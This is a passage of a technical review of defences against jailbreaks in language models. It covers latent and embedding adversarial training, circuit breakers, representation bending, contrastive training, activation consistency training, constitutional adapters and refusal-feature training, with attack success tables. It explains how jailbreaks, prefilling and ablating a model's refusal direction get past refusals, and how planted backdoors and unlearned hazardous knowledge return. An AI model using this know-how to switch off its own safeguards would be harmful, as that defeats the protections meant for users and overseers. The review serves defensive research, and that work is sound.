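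| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (automatic prompt search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
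| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Adding perturbations reduced attack success further than refusal training alone for every attack that still worked, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Much of the total drop in attack success came from refusal training, including 35 of the 42 points for prefilling. The last column combines embedding and latent perturbations, so we can't tell from the Llama-3 figures how much the latent ones contributed. On Llama-2, adding latent perturbations made the model more robust on average than using embedding perturbations alone.

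Manual inspection found that the judge model sometimes counted attacks that had mostly failed as successes, so the true attack success rates may be lower. However, Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their model by hand. In a separate comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

The method required 9 times as many passes through the network as refusal training, and R2D2 required 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, about 36 to 1.

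Giving LAT a target also helped against backdoors. The group took five models in which other researchers had planted triggers through reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies, barely weakened most of the backdoors and strengthened one. Adding targeted LAT made the replies to triggered prompts much safer in all five models. The researchers did not give the search the triggers, but they did tell it roughly what kind of harmful reply to aim for, which untargeted LAT is not told.

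The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to open-weight models. Sheshadri and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. LAT therefore weakened the attack slightly, but two examples were still enough to reverse most of the unlearning.

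### Perturbing only the input embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues left the layers alone and trained against perturbed embeddings in two ways. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) raises the probability of a safe reply and lowers that of a harmful one, while fine-tuning on ordinary conversations protects usefulness. The other version, called CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with its original self. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the original:

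m = log [π(s | x + δ) / π₀(s | x)] − log [π(u | x + δ) / π₀(u | x)]

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the log-odds from the unsafe reply u towards the safe reply s. The loss is zero when m = 1/(2β), which is 2 for β = 0.25. At that point, the odds in favour of the safe reply are e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were in the original model. Pushing them further raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

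They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN, in the table, is an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts automatically.

| | Phi-3-mini: original | CAT | CAPO | Mistral-7B: original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 25% | 5% | 0% | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| AutoDAN success | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR success | 40% | 40% | 0% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |
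| Harmless requests answered | 97.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Protection against perturbed vectors carried over to text attacks, but unevenly. When the group repeated CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations, robustness did not improve at all, so the gains came from the perturbations. CAT made little or no difference to PAIR's success on these two models, and the version of Mistral that did resist PAIR refused more than a third of harmless requests.

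The harmless requests in that test were short commands, worded like the harmful ones in the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and R2D2's, had partly learned to refuse that style. The models would refuse a harmless command but answer a politely worded question, even a harmful one. R2D2 did worst, answering only 42.5% of the harmless commands.

### How the methods fared in other hands

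*MixAT* (2025) introduced a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. This reflects the risk better than an average across attacks, because a real attacker who fails with one method will try another. The *MixAT* results below are for Llama-3-8B, tested on 40 requests with seven kinds of attack, including plain requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions.

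| | No defence | CAT | LAT, released model | LAT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken by at least one attack | 90% | 82.5% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Broken by PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Broken by GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| XSTest requests answered | 98.0% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 49.1 | 50.9 | 42.7 | 33.5 |

The released LAT model was clearly the most robust of these, but the MixAT team could not reproduce it with the public code. When they tried to tune LAT on another model, Zephyr-7B, improving either robustness or usefulness kept sharply reducing the other. The XSTest row also corrects the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. Their harmless requests came from GPT-4 and were evidently much easier to recognise as harmless than those in XSTest.

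A low average attack success rate can hide most of a model's remaining weakness. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B with four kinds of attack, which succeeded 5% of the time on average, compared with 85.6% for the undefended model. In the MixAT tests, at least one attack broke the same released model on 70% of requests. Much of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. Zhang and colleagues left out PAIR and two other methods that rewrite the request, each of which succeeded at least 40% of the time in the MixAT tests.

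LAT and CAT are much cheaper than R2D2. MixAT puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B at about $8 for LAT, $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. The bigger drawback may be worse answers, which multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss. Fu and Wang measured answer quality with AlpacaEval. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell much less, from 91% to 77%.

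### What latent training does to the refusal direction

None of these tests removed the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed it from three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They expected the noise from LAT to disperse refusal, so that no single vector would capture it.

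They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in activations for each pair at layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition to split the variation in these differences into components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much variance they explain. In the original model, the first component explained 49% of the variance and the second 5%. After embedding training the figures were similar, at 44% and 5%. After LAT they were 54% and 20%. LAT had made the second component a substantial part of refusal, but it had also concentrated the differences in fewer directions overall, with the first two components explaining about 75% of the variance.

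The group then ablated refusal directions in each model at all layers and tokens, using the difference in means from that model or another. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that the models still refused.

| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the original | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
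| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model was nearly nine points more robust to the original model's direction than to its own. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction than the other kinds of training do. The comparison with embedding training supports this, but the LAT and original models differ by only 3.5 points, and their confidence intervals overlap.

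An attacker who has the weights can try all of these directions and keep the most effective one, which changes the ranking. The embedding-trained model looks strongest when each model is attacked with its own direction, but its refusal rate falls to 13.7% under the LAT model's direction. Against its most damaging direction, each model loses most of its refusals, and the LAT model keeps slightly more than the other two, with a refusal rate of 16.9%.

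Abbas and colleagues suggest that exploring perturbed activations gave the model a more complete representation of refusal, which produced a better vector for the attacker. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that training may have just moved harmful requests further along the refusal axis, which the objective also allows. In the toy example from the start of this report, harmful requests sit at (3, 4) and harmless ones at (1, 4), with the midpoint at 2 on the refusal axis. A perturbation of length 1.5 can push a harmful request to 1.5, on the harmless side. Training could prevent this by moving harmful requests to (9, 4), where the midpoint is 5 and a push of 1.5 is too short to cross it. The loss would be low, but refusal would still lie on a single axis. Ablation would still send both kinds of request to (0, 4), because it removes the component along that axis whatever its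 length.

So a model can resist bounded noise without spreading refusal out, and in this experiment LAT mostly concentrated it. The study covers one model from 2023 and only the untargeted, single-layer form of LAT. Targeted training at four layers might shape refusal differently. LAT models are also among the baselines for DeepRefusal and in a 2026 comparison of defences.

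## 2024 to 2026: changing how models represent harmful content

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations, but its loss depends only on the model's reply. Other defences since 2024 calculate the loss from the activations themselves. The developer records the model's activations as it processes harmful text, then trains the model to produce different ones.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, gave the main argument for changing how models represent harmful content. Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful answers, so an attack only has to get past the refusal. An attacker can phrase a request for bomb instructions in many ways, but the model has to represent the instructions internally to write them, and Zou and colleagues argue that this representation doesn't depend on which attack led to it. If training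 makes the representation unusable, the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack. They call such a defence a circuit breaker and their own version representation rerouting.

### How rerouting works

Rerouting needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the group generated with an uncensored model. They removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's requests because they planned to test on HarmBench. The model should behave as before on the retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from XSTest.

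Llama-3-8B already refused well, so the group added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve that behavior during training. They also trained on harmful answers with the requests deleted, because a request might make the model start refusing and hide the activations they wanted to change. Adding these answers lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, two copies of the model read the same text. One is the frozen original. The other has low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. Write h for the original's activations and h′ for those of the copy in training. The two losses are

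rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on retained text

The rerouting loss is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) gives a loss of 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Because of the max, the loss stays at 0 if the new activation turns further, towards the opposite direction. The retain loss is the distance between the two activations, so it is 0 only if training has not changed the activation.

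The weights on the losses change over the T steps of training. At step t, the total is

loss = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the two weights started at 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 and 5. Early steps mostly disrupted the model's representations of harmful text, and later steps increasingly repaired the damage to its other representations. The rerouting loss applied at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

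### Why the output turns to nonsense

The rerouting loss moves harmful activations away from their original direction but doesn't specify a new one. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the vectors at right angles to a given activation span 3,999 dimensions. The loss links none of them to a refusal, and the later layers receive vectors unlike their usual inputs, so the model produces incoherent text. Zou and colleagues suggested sending harmful activations to the refusal direction or to the token that ends a reply, but left both to future work.

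A rerouted Llama-3 still refuses most plain harmful requests, because training on the retain set preserved that behaviour. The circuit breaker matters once an attack gets past the refusal. In one test, the researchers prefilled the start of a drug recipe, and the activations diverged from their original values from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing the prefill. When they disguised the drug's name in a similar test on Mistral, the activations changed only after the model had begun to write. The researchers consider it common for a model under attack to start a harmful answer and break down before it gives anything useful.

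Leaving the refusal examples out of the retain set made Llama-3 harder to attack, with attacks succeeding 0.6% of the time on average. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench requests in ten settings, some of which appear below. All figures except those in the last row are attack success rates.

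| | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steered activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
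| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

In the same tests, attacks on R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral, succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, and the model scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Rerouting also worked on a model that reads images, reducing the success rate of doctored pictures from 91.0% to 14.3%.

The row for steered activations is the most relevant to this report. That attack computes a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and adds it to the residual stream. Rerouting reduced its success on Llama-3 by a factor of ten. But direction ablation removes a whole component rather than adding a vector of fixed size, so we can't infer from this result how well a rerouted model would withstand ablation of its refusal direction.

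The protection also depends on the training data. When the group trained separate models on six categories of harm, each resisted its own category best. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

### Reading the activations without changing them

If harmful answers have recognisable activations, a developer could watch for them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called harmfulness probes, on the same two datasets. A probe checks the activation at each token of the reply, and if it flags one, the software stops the reply and shows a refusal message. They set the probes' threshold so that the monitored models refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted models did.

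Across five settings, attacks succeeded on Llama-3 32.6% of the time with no extra defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the figures in the same order were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The neural probe came close to rerouting on Mistral, and did slightly better than rerouting against altered embeddings and handwritten jailbreaks.

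Probes don't change the model's weights, and users get a clear refusal instead of gibberish. However, none of the attacks in these tests tried to evade the probes, as a determined attacker would. Like other filters, probes also don't protect open-weight models, while rerouting at least changes the weights that people download.

### Tests by other researchers

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) tested both released circuit-breaker models with stronger embedding-level attacks. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests against each model, whereas the original paper had reported 15.7% and 9.6%. Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any of several replies to a request was harmful.

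The same tests reached 100% attack success on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't unique to rerouting. Zou and colleagues had themselves called the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for hosted models, whose users can send only text. They consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight models. It is a fair test of those models, and its success refutes the claim that rerouting holds up even under worst-case assumptions about the attacker. It has little bearing on the results for text attacks and prefilling.

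It is less certain how many of those successes were useful to an attacker. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attack on the released Llama-3 model. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests according to HarmBench's classifier, but on 29.3% according to StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench classifier relies largely on the opening of a reply and misses its collapse into nonsense, which is the effect a circuit breaker is meant to have. Schwinn and Geisler used the same classifier, but they read 20 replies from their own attack and found only one that it had wrongly labelled harmful.

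The other main criticism is that the method makes models refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had reported a modest increase. On 500 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, still well below Claude 3 Opus's 20.6%. But *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, reported that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals.

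Both results can be right, because few WildChat requests are borderline. In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, its author repeated the WildChat test with similar results, and argued that the rerouted model had started to react to words instead of whole requests. For example, it refused to answer a user who said their neighbour was a drug dealer who liked guns, while the original Llama-3 responded with sympathy. A commenter objected that the model wasn't only matching words, since it also refused harmful requests phrased innocently or translated into French. Another saw no harm in refusing suspicious-looking requests. The author replied that a model can always catch more attacks by refusing more readily, so part of the gain in robustness may just be a change in which requests the model answers. The author still called circuit breakers "a major step forward".

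Later tests support the criticism. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, found that the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model answered 85.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, slightly more than the original model did. XSTest was in the circuit breaker's retain set, however, so a good score was expected. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, another dataset, it answered 52.4%, compared with 92.0% for the original. The group then trained their own circuit breaker on different data, and it answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts with almost the same average attack success. The choice of retained text may therefore explain much of the over-refusal, although some of the new training data came from WildJailbreak, which made that test easier.

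### Representation bending

Yousefpour and colleagues kept the general plan of rerouting but measured distance differently. Write v for the change in an activation, h′ − h. Their loss has four terms:

loss = ½‖v on safe text‖ − α‖v on unsafe text‖ − β · S + γ · KL

The first term keeps activations on safe text, including refusals of harmful requests, close to their original values. The next term has a minus sign, so training pushes activations on harmful answers as far as possible from their original values. S is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different harmful requests. Raising it makes them point in more similar directions, which the group hopes will produce consistent refusals. KL is the divergence between the original and new models' next-token probabilities on safe text.

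Rerouting measures an activation's change by cosine similarity and bending measures it by distance, so their results can differ. Suppose training takes (3, 4) to (30, 40). The direction is the same, so the cosine is 1 and the rerouting loss stays at its maximum. But the activation has moved a distance of 45, which greatly lowers the bending loss. Distance has no upper limit, whereas a cosine can't go below −1. As Simko and colleagues point out, the bending loss can therefore fall towards minus infinity, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that bending can be sensitive to its settings, particularly the weights on the loss terms.

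In their tests, the average success rate across eight kinds of attack fell from 60.6% to 3.3% on Mistral-7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 11.7% and 8.0% for the released circuit-breaker models. Llama-3 still answered 84.1% of the XSTest requests and 89.2% of the WildJailbreak ones. The share of WildJailbreak requests answered by the small Gemma-2-2B dropped more, from 98.8% to 82.8%.

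The outside tests were less favourable. Yousefpour and colleagues had measured 3.3% success for embedding attacks on Llama-3. Under Simko and colleagues' attack, which counted the best of six attempts, the figure was 39.0% by StrongREJECT and 73.2% by HarmBench's classifier. The released model scored 49.1% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, down from 75.4% before the defence, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. These losses are hard to reconcile with the original paper, where the average over eight ability tests, including GSM8K, fell by 1.2 points. A 26-point loss in mathematics alone would lower that average by 3.3 points, so either other scores rose or the two groups' test conditions differed in a way that affected the scores.

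When Yousefpour and colleagues forced a model trained with representation bending to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random tokens, much as models trained with representation rerouting do. They also found that fine-tuning on unsafe data brings the harmful behaviour back.

### Contrastive training

Neither rerouting nor bending explicitly requires harmful and harmless activations to end up apart from each other. Simko and colleagues added that requirement by borrowing the triplet loss from face recognition, where it pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. Let c be the average new activation over the harmful texts in a batch, d a distance and m a margin:

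harmless loss = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + m)

harmful loss = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

On harmless text, the new activation has to stay closer to its old value than to the harmful average c, by at least a margin m. On harmful text, the requirement is reversed. Suppose m = 5 and a harmful activation is 2 from c and 4 from its old value. The loss is 2 − 4 + 5 = 3. If training brings the activation to 1 from c and 9 from its old value, the sum is 1 − 9 + 5 = −3. Negative values count as zero, so the loss stops moving the activation. The margin thus gives the loss a lower bound, which bending's loss lacks. A KL term again protects ordinary behaviour.

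The strongest version also uses an idea from latent adversarial training. It inserts a small attack module at a random layer and trains the module to alter the activations until the model gives harmful replies. It adds these altered activations to the harmful examples. The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a later, stronger form of GCG.

| | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embeddings, HarmBench judge | Embeddings, StrongREJECT |
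|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Representation bending | 2.9% | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Contrastive | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Contrastive, with attack module | 0% | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The results in the embedding columns depend on the judge. None of the defences stops the attack according to HarmBench's classifier, and the attack module makes it more successful. According to StrongREJECT, however, the attack module is the best defence in the table. The embedding tests used only 41 requests, so each request accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

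When Simko and colleagues removed the term that separates harmless activations from harmful ones, the model did about as well overall, slightly worse against text attacks and slightly better against embedding attacks. This casts some doubt on the idea behind the method. The reduced version still beat representation bending, which it otherwise resembles, so the margin probably accounts for much of the improvement.

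The defended models scored almost as well as before on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal. Simko and colleagues warn that a model may become incoherent if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Training with the attack module took up to 12 hours on a single GPU. Mistral-7B remained more vulnerable than Llama-3.

### Matching disguised requests to plain ones

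The defences so far push harmful activations away from where they were. Activation consistency training pulls them to a place where the model already refuses. Many models refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same request dressed up as, say, a chemistry lesson. The method trains the model so that its activations on the disguised request match the original model's activations on the plain one:

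loss = Σ over layers and shared tokens of ‖h′(disguised) − h(plain)‖²

The two prompts may have no words in common, so the loss covers only the tokens they are certain to share, which are the roughly six formatting tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's reply. By then the model has read the whole request but hasn't started to reason or answer. If the match succeeds, the model refuses in ordinary words. The method's only target is the model's refusal of the plain request, so it can't improve on that refusal.

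Researchers introduced activation consistency training in 2025 for models that answer directly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied it to five models that reason in writing before they answer. They used about 100 pairs of harmful requests per model, each pair containing a plain request and a disguised version, and 100 harmless instructions. For comparison, they also trained the same models on outputs, teaching them to answer the disguised request with the reasoning and reply they had given to the plain one.

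They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack each defended model. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of 40 attempts worked.

| | Success, no defence | Success, activation training | Success, output training | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, activation training | MMLU, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
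| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15.3% | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |

This test is harder than the fixed attacks in most of the earlier papers because the attacker adapts to the defence. Activation training also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and in every model the drop was larger than with output training.

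The defence also seems to take effect before the model starts to reason. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to help. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training complied. When they also gave Qwen3-8B the first sentence of a harmful answer, it still refused all 82 requests.

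Yet the defence lies largely along one direction. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and undefended models' activations at the shared tokens. Adding this vector to the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made that model comply with most of them. This is harmless for a hosted model, and perhaps even useful, since a company could add the direction without any training. But if an open-weight model uses this defence, someone who controls its activations can switch off refusal, much as they could with the chat models of 2024. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning.

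### Adapters that a host can turn up

All of these methods need examples of harmful text. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used none. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on the constitution in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. Some were stories about an AI that acts on those values, and others were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult situation. They made a second collection of the same size from a handbook on careful work that contains no ethics, and trained a small adapter on each. The defence is the difference between the two:

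W′ = W + α(ΔW from the constitution − ΔW from the handbook)

W is one of the model's weight matrices, ΔW is the change an adapter makes to it, and α is a strength that the host can adjust while the model is running. Another version leaves the weights unchanged and adds vectors to the residual stream, with a size that depends on the current activation. Both versions shift the computation at every token towards whatever distinguishes the ethical documents from the merely careful ones, and neither has a target for harmful activations.

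The handbook adapter alone made the model easier to jailbreak in most single-prompt tests, consistent with earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. The subtraction removes some of this side effect of training on synthetic documents.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the weight version cut the success rate of the strongest of four fixed jailbreaks from 56% to under 2%. A safety instruction in the system prompt also worked well against the fixed jailbreaks, but it stopped working when the researchers put a long unrelated text between the instruction and the attack, while the adapters remained effective. Against attacks spread over several turns, the adapters did better than the alternatives but still failed often. The weight version cut the success rate of one such attack from 99% to 65–83% and of another from 95% to 47–67%, depending on the training run. Steering along the ordinary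 refusal direction lowered the rates by only 7 or 8 percentage points.

The adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on average, about as much as steering along the refusal direction did. The increase varied widely. On XSTest, it was 7, 16 and 35 points in three training runs of the weight version. That version also lowered scores by around 20 points on a coding benchmark where the undefended model scored 45.8%, and by 8 to 18 points on tool use. A host could limit these side effects to fewer people by keeping α low for most users and raising it when a conversation looks suspicious.

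Lowet and Kurzeja designed the adapters for companies that serve a model through an API, and did not test attacks that optimise against the adapter. Someone running an open-weight model could leave the adapter out or, if the developer had merged it into the weights, try to remove it. The directions that the activation version reads and writes were at right angles to the usual refusal direction. Ablating the refusal direction at one layer would therefore leave the adapter's contribution at that layer intact, though later layers might still have to use the refusal direction to turn that contribution into a refusal.

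## 2024 to 2025: training models to refuse without their refusal direction

Latent adversarial training spends most of its computation searching for damaging perturbations. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called ReFAT that skips this search. If most jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, a developer can remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. In 2025, a second method, DeepRefusal, combined the same idea with recovery examples.

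### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with 400 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. For the attacks that succeeded, they compared the activations at the last token of the request with and without the attack. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed away from refusal, and its cosine similarity was much higher with the reversed refusal direction than with a random direction.

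They then tested whether this shift caused the attacks to succeed. They ran the successful jailbreaks again but held the component along the refusal direction at its average value for the original requests. The attacks almost entirely stopped working. In the toy example from the start of this report, harmful requests sit at (3, 4), and a jailbreak might move one to (1, 5). The intervention would put it at (3, 5), which undoes the change along the refusal axis and keeps the rest.

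Arditi and colleagues had made models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, so holding the component at a high value could have made the models refuse everything. But they evidently still answered ordinary questions, since MT-Bench scores changed by at most 0.17 points out of 10 and MMLU scores by at most 0.8. The group gave no figure for borderline requests.

Coalson and Hong (2026) also found this shift in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, where six kinds of jailbreak all reduced the activation of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. The shift may not be the "universal mechanism" that Yu and colleagues call it, though. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and reports that attacks affect them differently. A role-play jailbreak called DAN suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact. PAIR made the request look harmless while the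 refusal direction became more active, and an attack that presents requests as code suppressed both directions. A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts probably mixes the two directions, so attacks that work differently can all appear to weaken "refusal". Removing the mixed direction in training would then imitate some attacks better than others.

### How close removal comes to the worst case

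Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation that adversarial training looks for. To test the claim, they took requests that the models refused and compared 100 vectors of length 1, namely the refusal direction and 99 random vectors. They injected each into the residual stream at every layer and ranked the vectors by how far they moved the model from a refusal towards a compliant reply. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. (The printed formula adds the direction instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a slip, because adding it makes refusal more likely.)

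Doing more damage than 99 random vectors is an easy test to pass. For a small perturbation, the damage is roughly proportional to its cosine with the most damaging direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, and the best of 99 random vectors will reach about 0.04. A vector with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore probably outrank them all, although it would be almost at right angles to the most damaging direction. The test also used vectors of fixed length, whereas ablation does not.

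Directions found by gradient descent are a harder comparison. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to make a model answer harmful requests when ablated, make it refuse harmless ones when added, and otherwise leave its replies unchanged. They tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Ablating the trained directions worked about as well as ablating the difference in means, but subtracting a fixed amount of them at one layer worked better on average than doing the same with the difference in means.

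So for an undefended model, the difference in means seems to be close to the most damaging single direction to ablate. This is a much narrower claim than one about worst-case perturbations in general, which can point in a different direction for every request. The claim also may not hold after training, which may move the model's weak points.

### ReFAT

ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations, and 150 requests from XSTest. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so every four steps the software recomputes it at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. With probability p, it then removes these directions from the activations of the harmful requests in the batch. The loss is

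L = −p · E[log π(r | x, directions removed)] − (1 − p) · E[log π(r | x)] − E[log π(y′ | x′)]

Here x is a harmful request and r its refusal, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ a helpful answer. The first term is low only if the model can recognise and refuse a harmful request without its refusal direction. The second term preserves refusal under normal conditions, and the third preserves helpfulness. Yu and colleagues found that p = 0.5 worked best, with the removal limited to roughly the last three quarters of the layers. Training for more than one pass through the data tended to make the model easier to attack. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

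The results below are for Llama-3-8B. The attack success rates are averages over three judge models, and the last row shows the number of passes through the network needed for one training example.

| | Original | Refusal training | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR success | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Success with refusal directions removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
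| XSTest requests answered | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.94 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| Forward/backward passes | – | 1/1 | 11/11 | 11/11 | 1.5/1 |

ReFAT defended slightly less well against GCG than the two methods that search for perturbations. Its clear advantage was against removal of the refusal directions, the attack used in its training. The attack's success rate also fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. ReFAT used about a ninth as many total passes as CAT or LAT and about a thousandth as many as R2D2.

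With its refusal directions removed, the ReFAT model often began in a chatty, agreeable tone and then refused, much like a model trained on recovery examples. Some GCG prompts still bypassed its refusals by pushing it to reply in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the harmless instructions used to compute their directions were too uniform in language and style, and suggest using more varied ones.

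### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a single method meant to defend against both prefilling and ablation. It first chooses one refusal direction r̂, as Arditi and colleagues did, from candidates at every layer and several token positions. This direction stays fixed during training.

During training, the software removes r̂ at random places. For each layer it sets Q to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and for each token at that layer it sets M in the same way. The activation h becomes

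h′ = h − Q · M · r̂r̂ᵀh

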